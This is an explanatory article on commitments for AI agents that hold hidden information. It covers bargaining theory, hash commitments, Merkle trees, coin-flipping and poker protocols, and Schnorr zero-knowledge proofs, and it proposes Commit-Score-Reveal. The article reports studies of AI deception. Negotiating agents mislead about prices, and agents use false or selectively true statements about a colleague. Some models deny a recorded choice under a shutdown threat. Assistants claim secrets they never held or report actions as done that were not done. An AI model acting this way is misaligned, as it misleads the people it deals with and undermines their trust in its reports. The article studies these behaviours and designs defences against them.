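# Verifiable commitments for AI agents with hidden information

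## Commitment, hidden information and deception

A verifiable commitment fixes something in advance, such as a bid, a pricing rule or a payment, in a way that lets others check later that nobody changed it. Economists have studied commitment as a source of bargaining power since the 1950s. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have used the word differently, to mean a way of sealing a value so that nobody can read it and its owner cannot change it. Both ideas are now relevant to AI agents, which are programs (mostly running on language models) that people authorise to negotiate, bid or buy for them. Such an agent nearly always holds private information, meaning facts relevant to the deal that the other side does not know.

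In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, two agents negotiate the price of a kilogram of white rice. The buyer's agent acts for someone who could buy the rice elsewhere for $2.00, and the seller's agent acts for someone who could sell it elsewhere for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each would still deal. Any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 splits the gain evenly. But suppose neither agent can see the other's reservation price. The seller's agent can claim that the rice cost $1.60, the buyer's agent can claim that a nearby shop sells it for $1.30, and neither can check the other's claim. Such an arrangement is plausible. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents haggle over real consumer products to forecast what happens when shoppers and business owners delegate such decisions.

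Agents in this position do mislead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran five off-the-shelf models against copies of themselves and had another model, which could see both true prices, score honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest). When only one side knew both prices, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". A second judge model gave more zeros, so the exact scores are uncertain, but both judges placed the informed agents on the dishonest side of the scale.

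### Payoffs, equilibrium and cheap talk

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, here the money gained compared with no deal. To keep the game small, the agents simultaneously name a price of either $1.20 or $1.80. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise both get nothing. Each cell gives the seller's payoff and then the buyer's, in dollars.

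| | Buyer bids $1.20 | Buyer bids $1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller asks $1.20** | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| **Seller asks $1.80** | 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.20 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The even split is not an equilibrium, because a seller who expects a bid of $1.80 does better by asking $1.80. Trade at $1.80 and trade at $1.20 are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each side randomly picks its tough price 60% of the time, so the deal fails 36% of the time. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls an equilibrium a complete prediction, but bargaining has several equilibria, and they divide the money differently.

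The seller is unlikely to reach the better outcome just by sending a message. Suppose it writes, before the offers, that its cost is $1.60. If that were true, an ask of $1.20 could only lose it money, so it would ask $1.80, and a buyer who believed it would bid $1.80. But a seller whose cost is $1.00 would want the buyer to believe the same thing and could send the same message, so the buyer learns nothing from it. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can help when the two sides want roughly the same outcome, but it is weak when the seller's cost is hidden.

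### Two meanings of "commitment"

The strategic meaning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is cheap talk, so he makes a recorded, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim has become true. A forfeit of only $3,000 would be too small, because he would still rather pay $16,500, or $19,500 in all, than lose the house.

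In the rice game, a penalty of $0.25 is enough to make the seller ask $1.80. If the seller must pay that sum to a third party whenever it sells below $1.80, it either loses $0.05 or gains only $0.25 by asking $1.20, depending on the buyer's bid. Asking $1.80 is then better whatever the buyer does, and a buyer who can see this bids $1.80.

A strategic commitment is a step an agent takes to influence others by limiting what it can or will want to do later. It is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to keep it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the limit as making reneging either impossible or subject to a penalty. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing freedom of action, changing future payoffs and manipulating risk. The house bet is an example of changing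 payoffs. Schelling's example of reducing freedom of action is a purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months.

An AI agent with a fixed price limit resembles that purchasing agent only if the other side can see that the limit is real and that nobody will edit it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an owner can change code after the other side has inspected it. Older ways of making commitments credible have gaps too, since contracts never cover every case, and reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players. Schelling noticed that even the house bet can fail, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

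A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. The sender computes it from the value and some random data, called a salt. To open the commitment, the sender reveals both, so that others can redo the computation and compare the result with the original string. The commitment is hiding if the string reveals nothing useful about the value, and binding if the sender cannot open it to a different value.

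In the rice game, suppose the seller's agent seals an ask of $1.80 and sends the string before the buyer bids. The buyer can't tell whether the string contains $1.80 or $1.20, and no payoffs have changed, so the buyer faces the same decision as before. The seal does prevent the seller from waiting for the bid and then passing off a different ask as its original one. But Schelling's bet works because the seller of the house sees it and because backing out costs money, whereas a sealed string hides the ask and adds no penalty for abandoning it. Opening the string at once would reveal the ask, but nothing in the mathematics would stop the agent from selling at $1.20 afterwards.

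The mathematics also doesn't force anyone to open the string. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) shows how an auctioneer can exploit this when bidders first seal their bids and then reveal them. If the rules count an unopened bid as zero, a dishonest auctioneer can seal a range of fake bids, look at the real ones, and open only the fakes that push up the winner's price, even though every string is perfectly binding. The proposed remedy is a fine on every unopened bid, paid to the winner, which adds a strategic commitment to the cryptographic one. Most of the paper is about when a large enough fine exists.

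### What an agent can hide

The rice seller's agent might be hiding any of three things, and they call for different tools.

An agent may hide a choice it has already made, such as the asking price it settled on before the bid arrived. The agent might then change that choice after seeing the bid, and a seal that holds until both sides have chosen prevents this.

An agent may hide a fact about the world, such as what the rice cost. Sealing helps much less with facts. An agent can seal "$1.60" when the invoice says $1.00, and later open the string correctly. The commitment shows that the agent hasn't changed its claim. Whether the claim matches the invoice is a question of source integrity, which needs evidence from outside the string.

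An agent may also hide its policy, meaning the rule, program or model that turns its observations into actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a hired shopping agent that favours its provider's own products over better ones, while the client cannot inspect how it chooses. A commitment to the policy would stop the provider from later showing an auditor a less biased one. Someone would still have to prove that the agent used the committed policy to make a given choice.

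A promise about a future act differs from a commitment to hidden information because there is no value yet to seal and later open. If the seller's agent writes "we will deliver on Friday", sealing that text would prove what the agent said but do nothing to ensure delivery. The important questions are whether the agent can deliver and what enforces the promise.

An AI agent may be unable to do what it promises. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that say "I will remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes. Four fairly small open models, given no tools and no description of their set-up, either promised something impossible or reported it as already done in 45.9% of replies to such requests. A frontier model did so in 4.4%. Agents may also be unwilling to do what they say. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026),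 44% of agents' announcements of their next move were false even where the rules did not permit lying.

On enforcement, Schelling remarks that corporations enjoy a "right" to be sued, which benefits them because nobody would lend to a firm without it. Ciliberto and colleagues doubt that this carries over to software, because the law does not generally treat an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, and compensation cannot undo every harm. They would rather prevent the breach. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a formal contract, and each booking or payment goes through only with a machine-checkable proof that it respects the terms. If the agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission and has no recorded quality rating, the booking fails.

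### Four questions to ask of any commitment

All these devices are called commitments, so it is easy to assume that one has the strengths of another. They differ in whether the content is fixed, whether it stays hidden, whether others can check it, and what happens if someone breaches the commitment.

| Commitment | Content fixed? | Stays hidden? | Others can check? | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
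| Seller's bare statement that it will not go below $1.80 | No | No, and it is meant for the buyer to hear | No | Nothing |
| House buyer's bet (Schelling) | Yes, unless the third party cancels it | No, the seller has to see it | Yes, from the record | Buyer forfeits $5,000 |
| Sealed auction bid | Yes | Yes, until opening | Yes, once the bidder opens it | A false opening fails the check; refusing to open costs nothing unless the rules add a fine |
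| Travel contract (Ciliberto and colleagues) | Yes, from signing | Terms no, passport contents yes | Yes, both parties can verify the software that enforces it | The software refuses the forbidden act beforehand |

The bet and the travel contract differ in timing. A breach of the bet is ex post verifiable, meaning that others can establish it afterwards but nothing prevents it beforehand. That is enough when the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating and the cheater can pay it.

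Cryptography answers the first three questions well. The fourth belongs mostly to game theory and its applied branch, mechanism design, which looks for rules that reward honest behaviour. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), mechanism design and cryptographic verification developed independently, and neither is sufficient by itself. The auction with the fake bids supports the second point.

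### What counts as deception

Deception here means causing another agent to hold a false belief for one's own advantage, through either a false statement or a selective true one. Readers could object to both parts of this definition.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, namely whether a signal leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the sender. It leaves out intent, which the word implies in ordinary speech, partly because intent is hard to establish in practice. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) read the written reasoning of agents that made false claims at work. Twenty agents first acknowledged that the claim was false, and eighteen of those then argued the doubt away before sending the message. It is hard to say whether they intended to deceive, but the colleague who read the message was misinformed either way.

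True statements can deceive, and the same experiment is the best reply to the other objection, that they cannot. Agents staffed a project for four employees, two of whom had privately said that they would not work with a colleague, Bob, because of past harassment. The agents had instructions to keep private matters private, and a chairing agent kept pressing them for reasons. Of the 135 agents (all on open models) that tried to avoid the pairing, 41 made false claims. Another 66 said nothing specifically false but presented some true consideration, such as real past work, as though it were the reason. A definition limited to false statements would miss this larger group. These counts come from one scenario built to create the conflict, so they don't measure how often agents deceive in general.

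The remaining 28 did not deceive, mostly because they declined to explain. Keeping a secret cannot in itself count as deception, or every sealed bid would be deceptive. *AgentDecept* (2026), which sorts deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation, says that silence alone does not establish concealment. The agent must have known the fact, and the fact must matter enough that omitting it gives the user a false understanding. A buyer who knows that the seller's floor is sealed has no false belief about it. Schelling similarly distinguishes deceiving about facts from holding firm as a tactic. A seller that has posted a forfeit and announces that it will not go below $1.80 is telling the truth, even if it is driving a hard bargain.

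Selective truth is harder to catch through verification, because every check can pass. In a variant of the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, a coworker called George asked for a meeting at four o'clock, shortly before Bob proposed the same time, his only free hour. Agents on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cited George's meeting as a fixed obstacle in eight runs out of ten. The calendar entry was real, and a cryptographic proof of it would have been valid. Yet in control runs, where the employee did not want to avoid Bob, the agents usually asked George to move his meeting.

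## Sealing a hidden choice with a hash

The usual way to seal a choice is with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even one digit gives a string that looks unrelated. The only known way to recover an unknown text from its string is to guess it, which is roughly what makes a hash commitment hiding. The commitment is binding because nobody has found two texts that give the same string.

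Suppose the rice seller's agent has settled on an ask of $1.80 and wants to seal it until the buyer has bid.

1. The agent's software draws a salt, here 128 random bits.
2. It computes h = SHA256(salt || 1.80), where || means "followed by", and sends h to the buyer. It keeps the salt and the price to itself.
3. The buyer bids.
4. The agent opens the commitment by sending the salt and the price.
5. The buyer hashes the two together and compares the result with h.

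An agent that sealed $1.20 could pass this check with $1.80 only by finding a salt that, combined with $1.80, hashes to the string it already sent. Each attempt has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of succeeding. The two sides should also agree on the salt's length beforehand. Otherwise the seller could open the same string to either of two prices, because a salt ending in 1 followed by "1.80" is the same text as that salt without its final 1 followed by "11.80".

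Agents can run these steps in ordinary messages. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose adding them to Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025 for messages between agents that may have different owners. In their format, a sealed bid carries a commitment hash, and software checks it at the reveal against the bid and its nonce (or salt). A hash can seal an untruthful bid as well as a truthful one. In their auction trials, where the rules made truthful bidding the best policy, one model bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 trials. A second model was usually close but bid the exact value only once.

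### Why the salt is needed

If the seller leaves out the salt, the buyer can hash "1.20" and "1.80" and see which result matches h. A longer list of possibilities gives little more protection. In Bulls-and-Cows, a code-breaking game that Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) study in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, one player picks a five-digit number with no repeated digit and no leading zero. There are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 such numbers, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second. With a 128-bit salt, a snooper would have to try every candidate with each of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts. Most things an agent might want to seal, such as prices and dates, have few possible values, so hiding them depends almost entirely on the salt.

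Each commitment needs its own salt. If an agent uses the same salt twice, commitments to the same value will be identical strings, and opening the first commitment reveals the salt, which lets anyone test guesses about the second.

### Many values under one root

A seller with eight products may want to seal a floor price for each. It could hash the whole list at once, but then it could not open one price without revealing the other seven. A Merkle tree avoids this. The seller hashes each price with its own salt, which gives eight strings called leaves. It joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair to get four strings, then repeats the process to get two, and then one. The seller publishes only this last string, called the root.

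To open the third price, the seller reveals the price, its salt, the hash of leaf 4, the hash covering leaves 1 and 2, and the hash covering leaves 5 to 8. The buyer hashes upwards from leaf 3 and checks that the result matches the published root. An opening needs three extra hashes for eight values and twenty for a million. The other prices stay hidden because each leaf has its own salt. Without the salt, the buyer could find the price in leaf 4 by hashing guesses until one matched.

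### Coins and cards by telephone

Cryptographers worked out the basic idea for people who could not see each other. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) describes a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Neither trusts the other to report the result. Alice picks a number x and sends Bob a scrambled version, f(x), from which he cannot tell whether x is even or odd. Bob guesses which it is, and Alice then reveals x, which she cannot change after hearing his guess. Whoever follows the rules gets a fair toss, even if the other wants to cheat.

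Blum was not sure that a perfect scrambling function existed, so he built the toss from squaring. Bob multiplies two large primes to get n. Alice secretly picks a number x and sends the remainder when x² is divided by n. If n = 3 × 7 = 21, Alice sends 4 whether she picked 2 or 5, because 25 leaves a remainder of 4. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol gives −1 for 2 and +1 for 5, and Bob has to guess the sign. No amount of computing power helps him, because 4 fits both. Alice could cheat only if she knew both numbers. But their difference, 3, is a factor of 21, and in general anyone who finds such a pair can factor n, which is hard when n is large.

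Blum's coin toss therefore hides perfectly but binds only while factoring stays hard. A hash commitment with an ample salt relies on limits to computing power for both hiding and binding. No scheme can be perfect at both. If a commitment string fits only one value, someone with unlimited computing power can find that value by trying every possibility, and if it fits two, a sender with the same power can find the second. Blum expected a 160-digit n to resist factoring for about five years and barred lawsuits after that, partly because Alice could fool the judge once the factors were known. Mathematicians have since factored numbers of that size. A commitment that has to hold for decades needs a larger security margin than one that has to last for a single auction.

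Dealing poker fairly is harder than tossing a coin, because the players must also avoid holding the same card. *Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979) first proves that two people cannot deal fairly over the telephone, and then explains how to do it. In the proof, each player is dealt one card from a deck of three. If the messages they exchange leave only one card that Alice might hold, Bob can work out her card. If they leave all three, she might hold the same card as Bob. So they must leave exactly two, and the same argument applies to Bob's card. Two pairs drawn from three cards must overlap, so both players could hold the same card.

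The proof assumes a player can work through every possibility, but the practical method relies on encryption that would take too long to break. The encryption has to commute, meaning two people can each lock a card and then remove their locks in either order. Bob locks and shuffles the whole deck and sends it to Alice. She returns five cards for Bob to unlock as his hand. She then picks five for herself, adds her own lock and sends them to Bob, who removes his lock without being able to read them. At the end, both reveal their keys and check the game.

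Careless versions of the scheme can still allow cheating. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* describes two attacks on them. In one, the cheater pads card names such as "TWO OF CLUBS" with deliberately chosen bits that look random.

Alice and Bob each have somewhere private to keep a number or a key between messages. An AI agent may have no such place.

### Does a language model have a choice to seal?

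*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot asked to think of an object does not settle on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names something that fits, but if the player regenerates that reply, it sometimes names something else. A person who had thought of an object would name the same one both times. A footnote mentions a remedy, which is to have the agent write the object down, either in a hidden monologue or in coded form in the chat.

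Kocakir and Ugurdag examine where a chat system could keep an unspoken number. The model's weights are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. The transcript carries over from turn to turn, but the user can read it. The system also keeps intermediate results in its processors' memory (the "key-value cache"), but these follow entirely from the weights and the text so far. The only random step is picking the next word, and that word goes into the text. So if a model "decides" on 73685 without writing it, the hardware holds no record that it chose that number over any other.

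Hidden reasoning is an exception. Many current models write private notes before they answer, and a number could last between turns if the model wrote it in those notes and the system kept them. Many systems discard the notes after each turn, but recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers carry it forward.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into an impossibility result. They consider an agent that draws its reply y from a distribution π(· | H, x), which depends only on the public conversation so far, H, and the player's latest message, x. Suppose the agent is hosting Hangman with a six-letter word, no letters are known yet, and the player asks whether there is an A. The host must say yes if the word is GALAXY and no if it is JUNGLE. But H and x are the same in both cases, so the distribution of replies is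 also the same and cannot be right for both words. Adding randomness does not help. To answer correctly in both cases, the agent would have to put something in the public conversation that distinguishes them, and then the word would no longer be secret.

The proof applies only to a host that could have chosen either word. It doesn't apply to a program that always plays "planet", because the program's answers fit that one word even while the transcript still allows others. The same is true of a program that computes its word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule. But anyone with a copy of either program could work out the word in advance. Real models are also somewhat predictable. When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their words, GPT-OSS 120B favoured "planet", the smaller GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python", and Qwen3 235B favoured "apple". An opponent who knew this would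 start with a good guess, which is a reason to have a random number generator choose the word.

The same study tested whether real agents keep to one word by having each agent host Hangman for four turns, then copying the conversation into several branches. In one branch, the player asked the agent to reveal the word. In the others, the player asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fit the game so far, including the revealed word. An agent passed if it confirmed only the revealed word. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each set-up passed.

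| Set-up | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Best of four memory systems that retrieve past text | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model decides to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The larger models did little better in plain chat, as the proof would suggest. Retrieval systems failed because they store only what has been said in the conversation, and nobody had said the word. Private notes usually worked with fewer than 100 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning. But they were not always enough in a second task, where the agent played a patient with a hidden illness. With notes rewritten every turn, the models scored 70%, 96%, 18% and 56%. Qwen3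 32B, which scored 18%, tended to reveal the diagnosis.

These are fairly small open models, but commercial products behaved the same way in a brief check in November 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each said they had thought of a word, answered a guess about the letter A, and admitted when pressed that they had no word stored. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary shows that it chose GALAXY on the first turn. On the next turn it told the player that there was no A, on the grounds that the word was JUNGLE. It later offered to restart with a hash of the word. A hash would have exposed a switch, but an agent that publishes h and then loses the word and the salt can't open its commitment.

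The problem is narrower in a negotiation than in a parlour game. The owner usually sets the reservation price in instructions that the other side can't see, so the agent can read it on every turn. The problem arises with things the agent is supposed to decide during the negotiation, such as a planned final offer. Unless some part of the system records that decision, there is nothing to hash.

### How a missing secret shows

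Bulls-and-Cows can be used to measure how quickly a host without a secret contradicts itself. The host scores each guess by how many digits are right and in the right place (+) and how many are right but in the wrong place (−). If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2. After every answer, a computer can list which of the 27,216 possible secrets still fit. Once none fit, the host has contradicted itself, and later answers can't fix this.

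Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated several kinds of host against a guesser that always picks a number consistent with the answers so far. With an honest host, the median count of possible numbers fell from 3,864 after one guess to 542 after two, about 54 after three, 5 after four and 1 after five. A host that gave plausible answers but ignored earlier guesses and answers had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and all of them by turn seven. A host that took the earlier turns into account 95% of the time still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and one that did so 80% of the time contradicted itself in 41%.

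A more careful host can avoid contradicting itself. On each turn it picks at random one of the numbers that still fit its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and then forgets it. The guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and an honest one. The two hosts produce the same games with the same probabilities, so no player could use the answers to tell them apart, even though this host has no fixed number until the last few answers leave only one possibility.

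A missing commitment matters mainly because a host with no fixed number can choose its answers to suit itself. The study's adversarial host always gave the answer that left the most possible numbers remaining. It never contradicted itself, but the guesser needed an average of 8.37 guesses to beat it, 41% more than against an honest host. All but two of the 300 games lasted for at least eight guesses.

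The same trick works in bargaining. Suppose the rice seller's agent says it has a floor price in mind and will accept the first offer at or above it. The buyer offers $1.20, then $1.40, then $1.60, and the agent rejects each one as too low. These replies are consistent with a floor of $1.70, but also with an agent that had no floor and was waiting to see how high the buyer would go. The buyer can't distinguish the two cases by comparing the replies, but could if the agent had sealed its floor before bargaining and opened it at the end.

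### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

The simulated hosts are idealised, so Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026. A web page read the guesses aloud in Turkish, and the experimenter typed in ChatGPT's spoken scores. In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number and contradicted itself.

| Game | First contradiction | Numbers still possible just before | Number named at the end |
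|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 4 | 3 | 12450, which conflicts with 8 of its 8 answers |
| 2 | Turn 5 | 2 | 46780, which conflicts with 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Turn 5 | 30 | 63751, which conflicts with 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Turn 7 | 1 | 34785, which conflicts with 5 of 7 |
| 5 | Turn 6 | 2 | None: it said that it had forgotten |

In the first few turns, the list of possible numbers shrank about as fast as it would with an honest host, so a player would have had no reason for suspicion. In the fourth game, the first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the page guessed it, ChatGPT scored it +2. In the fifth game, ChatGPT gave the same score five times in a row, which suggests that it was repeating itself rather than scoring the guesses.

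Five games on one account, in one language, are too few for a precise error rate. The simulated host that best matched the results respects the history on about 30% of turns, but any rate up to 60% was compatible with them. The games also don't show why the system failed, because OpenAI does not publish how its voice product handles reasoning between turns. They do show that a widely used assistant can claim to hold a secret when no possible secret fits its answers. The claim is false, but it is hardly deception in the sense used here, because the assistant gains nothing from it.

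### Commit-Score-Reveal

The proposed repair, Commit-Score-Reveal, keeps the secret number outside the model. When a game starts, a server draws the number and a 128-bit salt, stores both in a write-once record, and returns h = SHA256(salt || number). The model tells the player that it has locked a number and gives the start of h. For each guess, the model sends the digits to a scoring program and announces the result. At the end of the game, the server releases the number and the salt, and the player's software checks them against h.

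Each part deals with a different failure. The stored record prevents forgetting, even if the chat grows so long that the system drops the early turns. The scoring program prevents mistakes in comparing digits. The model cannot read the record before the end, so a player can't talk it into revealing the number. The hash exposes cheating by the adversarial host, which would have to open the string to a number it had never sealed. A simpler fix would be to put the number in a hidden instruction to the model. The model could then stay consistent with that number, but the player would still have to trust whoever wrote the instruction, and the model could still reveal the number.

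Players need to keep the full hash h, which the app would display, because the spoken version has only eight characters, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. A dishonest host could try different salts until another number gave the same eight characters, which ordinary hardware can do quickly. A matching hash shows only that the number is the original one, so players should also rescore their old guesses once they know the number. Kocakir and Ugurdag have not reported games with the protocol switched on, but its consistency comes from ordinary code, so it does not depend on how well the model plays.

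For an agent that bids or negotiates, the record would have to contain a choice the model made. The agent could send its bid to the server, which would seal it and later reveal the recorded bid, even if the model by then gave a different one.

### Denying a choice that exists

In the Hangman and voice tests, there was no secret for the model to stay faithful to. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give false answers about a choice they have recorded. Three models played twenty questions, and each had to write its selected object in a labelled field of every reply. Because the model read this text on its next turn, forgetting could not explain a false answer.

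After some opening questions, the experimenters copied the conversation into "parallel worlds", one for each object still possible, and asked in each whether that was the object. A model that sticks to its choice says yes in exactly one world. The experimenters counted a game as deceptive if the model said no in all of them. With no stakes mentioned, none of the three models did this. When the instructions said that a yes would lose the game, the rates were 0% for GPT-4o, 1.28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32% for Qwen3 235B. When the instructions also said that losing meant being shut down, GPT-4o stayed at 0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 26.72% and Qwen3 235B to 42.00%.

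The measure uses only the yes and no answers, so it can't distinguish a model that quietly wrote a new object in each world, and truthfully denied that it was the one asked about, from a model that wrote "apple" and denied having chosen an apple. Both break the instruction to keep the object fixed, but only the second is a plain lie about the current choice. The models are also older and the shutdown threat is blunt, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would do either in a real negotiation.

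The method also has a more practical limit. An experimenter can copy a conversation, but someone bargaining with another company's agent sees only one copy, where a single "no" looks ordinary. A hash gives that person a similar check. If the agent's software had sealed "apple" at the start, opening the string at the end would show that the "no" was false.

### Refusing to open

The auctioneer with the fake bids profited by leaving some strings unopened. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, describe a small game that shows why the rule for unopened strings matters. The first player seals one of two options in an envelope, and the second player names one of the two. The first player then either opens the envelope or destroys it. She wins 1 if she opens it and the options differ. She loses 1 if they are the same or if she destroys the envelope.

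The game is even when the players choose at random. But if destroying the envelope cancels the round, the first player will open it whenever she has won and destroy it whenever she has lost. She then gains 1 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, so she takes an average of 0.5 per round from the second player, even though the envelope is as secure as before. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, an equilibrium of the game with envelopes carries over to the version with cryptographic commitments. A designer can therefore work out the rules for unopened envelopes first and deal with the cryptography separately.

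Blum saw the same problem. Alice learns the result of the toss before Bob does, so she might stop answering when she loses and claim that his guess never arrived. Blum has the players sign their messages, and a judge (who could be a computer program) can demand the signed messages and force the players to finish the toss. Software agents dealing across borders for small sums will rarely have such a judge. Counting an unopened string as a loss works when the rules define losing. What counts as losing is less clear in an auction, so designers use deposits that the sender forfeits by not opening the string.

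Any penalty for failing to open will also apply to agents that fail by accident, because an agent that restarts and loses its salt looks exactly like one that refuses. This is another reason to store the salt outside the model, and to agree on the deadline and the penalty before anyone seals a choice.

### Copying and multiple seals

A rival can copy a commitment without being able to read it. Suppose two rice sellers send sealed asking prices to the same buyer. The second seller waits for the first one's string and sends an identical one. When the first seller opens its commitment, the second repeats the same salt and price, and the check succeeds, even though the second seller didn't know the price when it committed.

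With some other kinds of commitment, a copier can beat a sealed value instead of only matching it. A Pedersen commitment, which uses modular arithmetic instead of a hash, seals the value m as c = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are fixed public numbers and r is random. Anyone can multiply c by g to get gᵐ⁺¹hʳ, a valid commitment to m + 1. In an auction counted in cents, a bidder could use this to beat a sealed bid by one cent, then open its own commitment once the rival revealed m and r.

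The usual defence is to include the sender's name and the transaction in the sealed text, so that h = SHA256(salt || sender || transaction || value), with a fixed format for each part. If another party copies the hash, opening it reveals the original sender's name. Blum's signed messages similarly repeat the numbers from earlier steps so that a court can tell which coin toss they belong to.

The sender can also seal several values and later open the convenient one. An agent that sells market forecasts could seal "up" for half of its prospects and "down" for the other half, then show each group only the openings that came true. Ten yes-or-no forecasts have 1,024 possible sequences, and an agent that seals all of them can later produce a perfect record, even though every string in it is binding. The seller of rice could also send one buyer a sealed floor of $1.10 and another a floor of $1.70.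 A buyer who insists on exactly one string before the talks begin knows that the seller has fixed one value for that buyer, but not what the seller has told anyone else. Receivers need some way to compare what they were sent, such as a public log that exposes duplicate and conflicting commitments.

An agent can use a Merkle tree to play the same trick with a single published string. It could put "up" in one leaf and "down" in another, publish the root, and later open whichever leaf turned out to be right, since either opening would pass. The sender and receiver therefore have to agree in advance what each position in the tree stands for, and the receiver has to check the position as well as the value.

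## Proving a fact about a hidden value

Opening a commitment reveals the whole value, which is often more than the other side needs. Suppose the rice buyer doesn't want to waste time on a seller whose floor price is above $1.50. The seller could open its sealed floor of $1.00, but the buyer would then offer $1.00. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show the buyer that the sealed floor is no higher than $1.50 and reveal nothing else.

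For example, a player can draw a card from an ordinary deck, keep it face down, and prove that it is red by laying out 26 black cards from the other 51. A deck has only 26 black cards, so the hidden card must be red, but the proof doesn't reveal whether it is a heart or a diamond.

Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always prove a true statement, as a player with a red card can always find 26 black cards in the rest of the deck. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. A player with a black card, for example, would find only 25 other black cards. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers test for zero knowledge by asking whether someone without the secret could have produced an equally convincing record of the exchange. If so,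 the record can't contain anything useful about the secret.

The card proof also depends on the player using an ordinary deck. If the player had secretly added a 27th black card, the proof would succeed even if the face-down card were black.

### A Schnorr proof in small numbers

Schnorr's protocol lets someone prove that they know a secret number x. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Multiplication is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. Because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, and exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

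The secret is x = 7, and the prover publishes y = 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Recovering x from y is called finding a discrete logarithm. Here it takes at most eleven tries, but the groups used in practice are so large that no published method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

1. The prover picks a random number, w = 3, and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, e = 5.
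3. The prover sends z = w + ex = 3 + 35 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals a × yᵉ. Here 2⁵ leaves 9, and 8 × 13⁵ also leaves 9.

The two sides agree because 2ʷ⁺ᵉˣ equals 2ʷ × (2ˣ)ᵉ. The random w prevents the verifier from working out x from z.

To see why the protocol is sound, suppose a prover has sent a = 8 and could answer both challenge 5 and challenge 6. The answers would be 5 and 1, and their difference, 1 − 5 = −4, is 7 modulo 11, which is the secret. So anyone who can answer two challenges for the same a can work out x, and a prover who can't work out x can answer at most one challenge in eleven. Real versions have so many possible challenges that a lucky guess is not a practical concern. The prover needs a new w each time because, by the same calculation, two answers based on the same w would reveal x to anyone who saw them.

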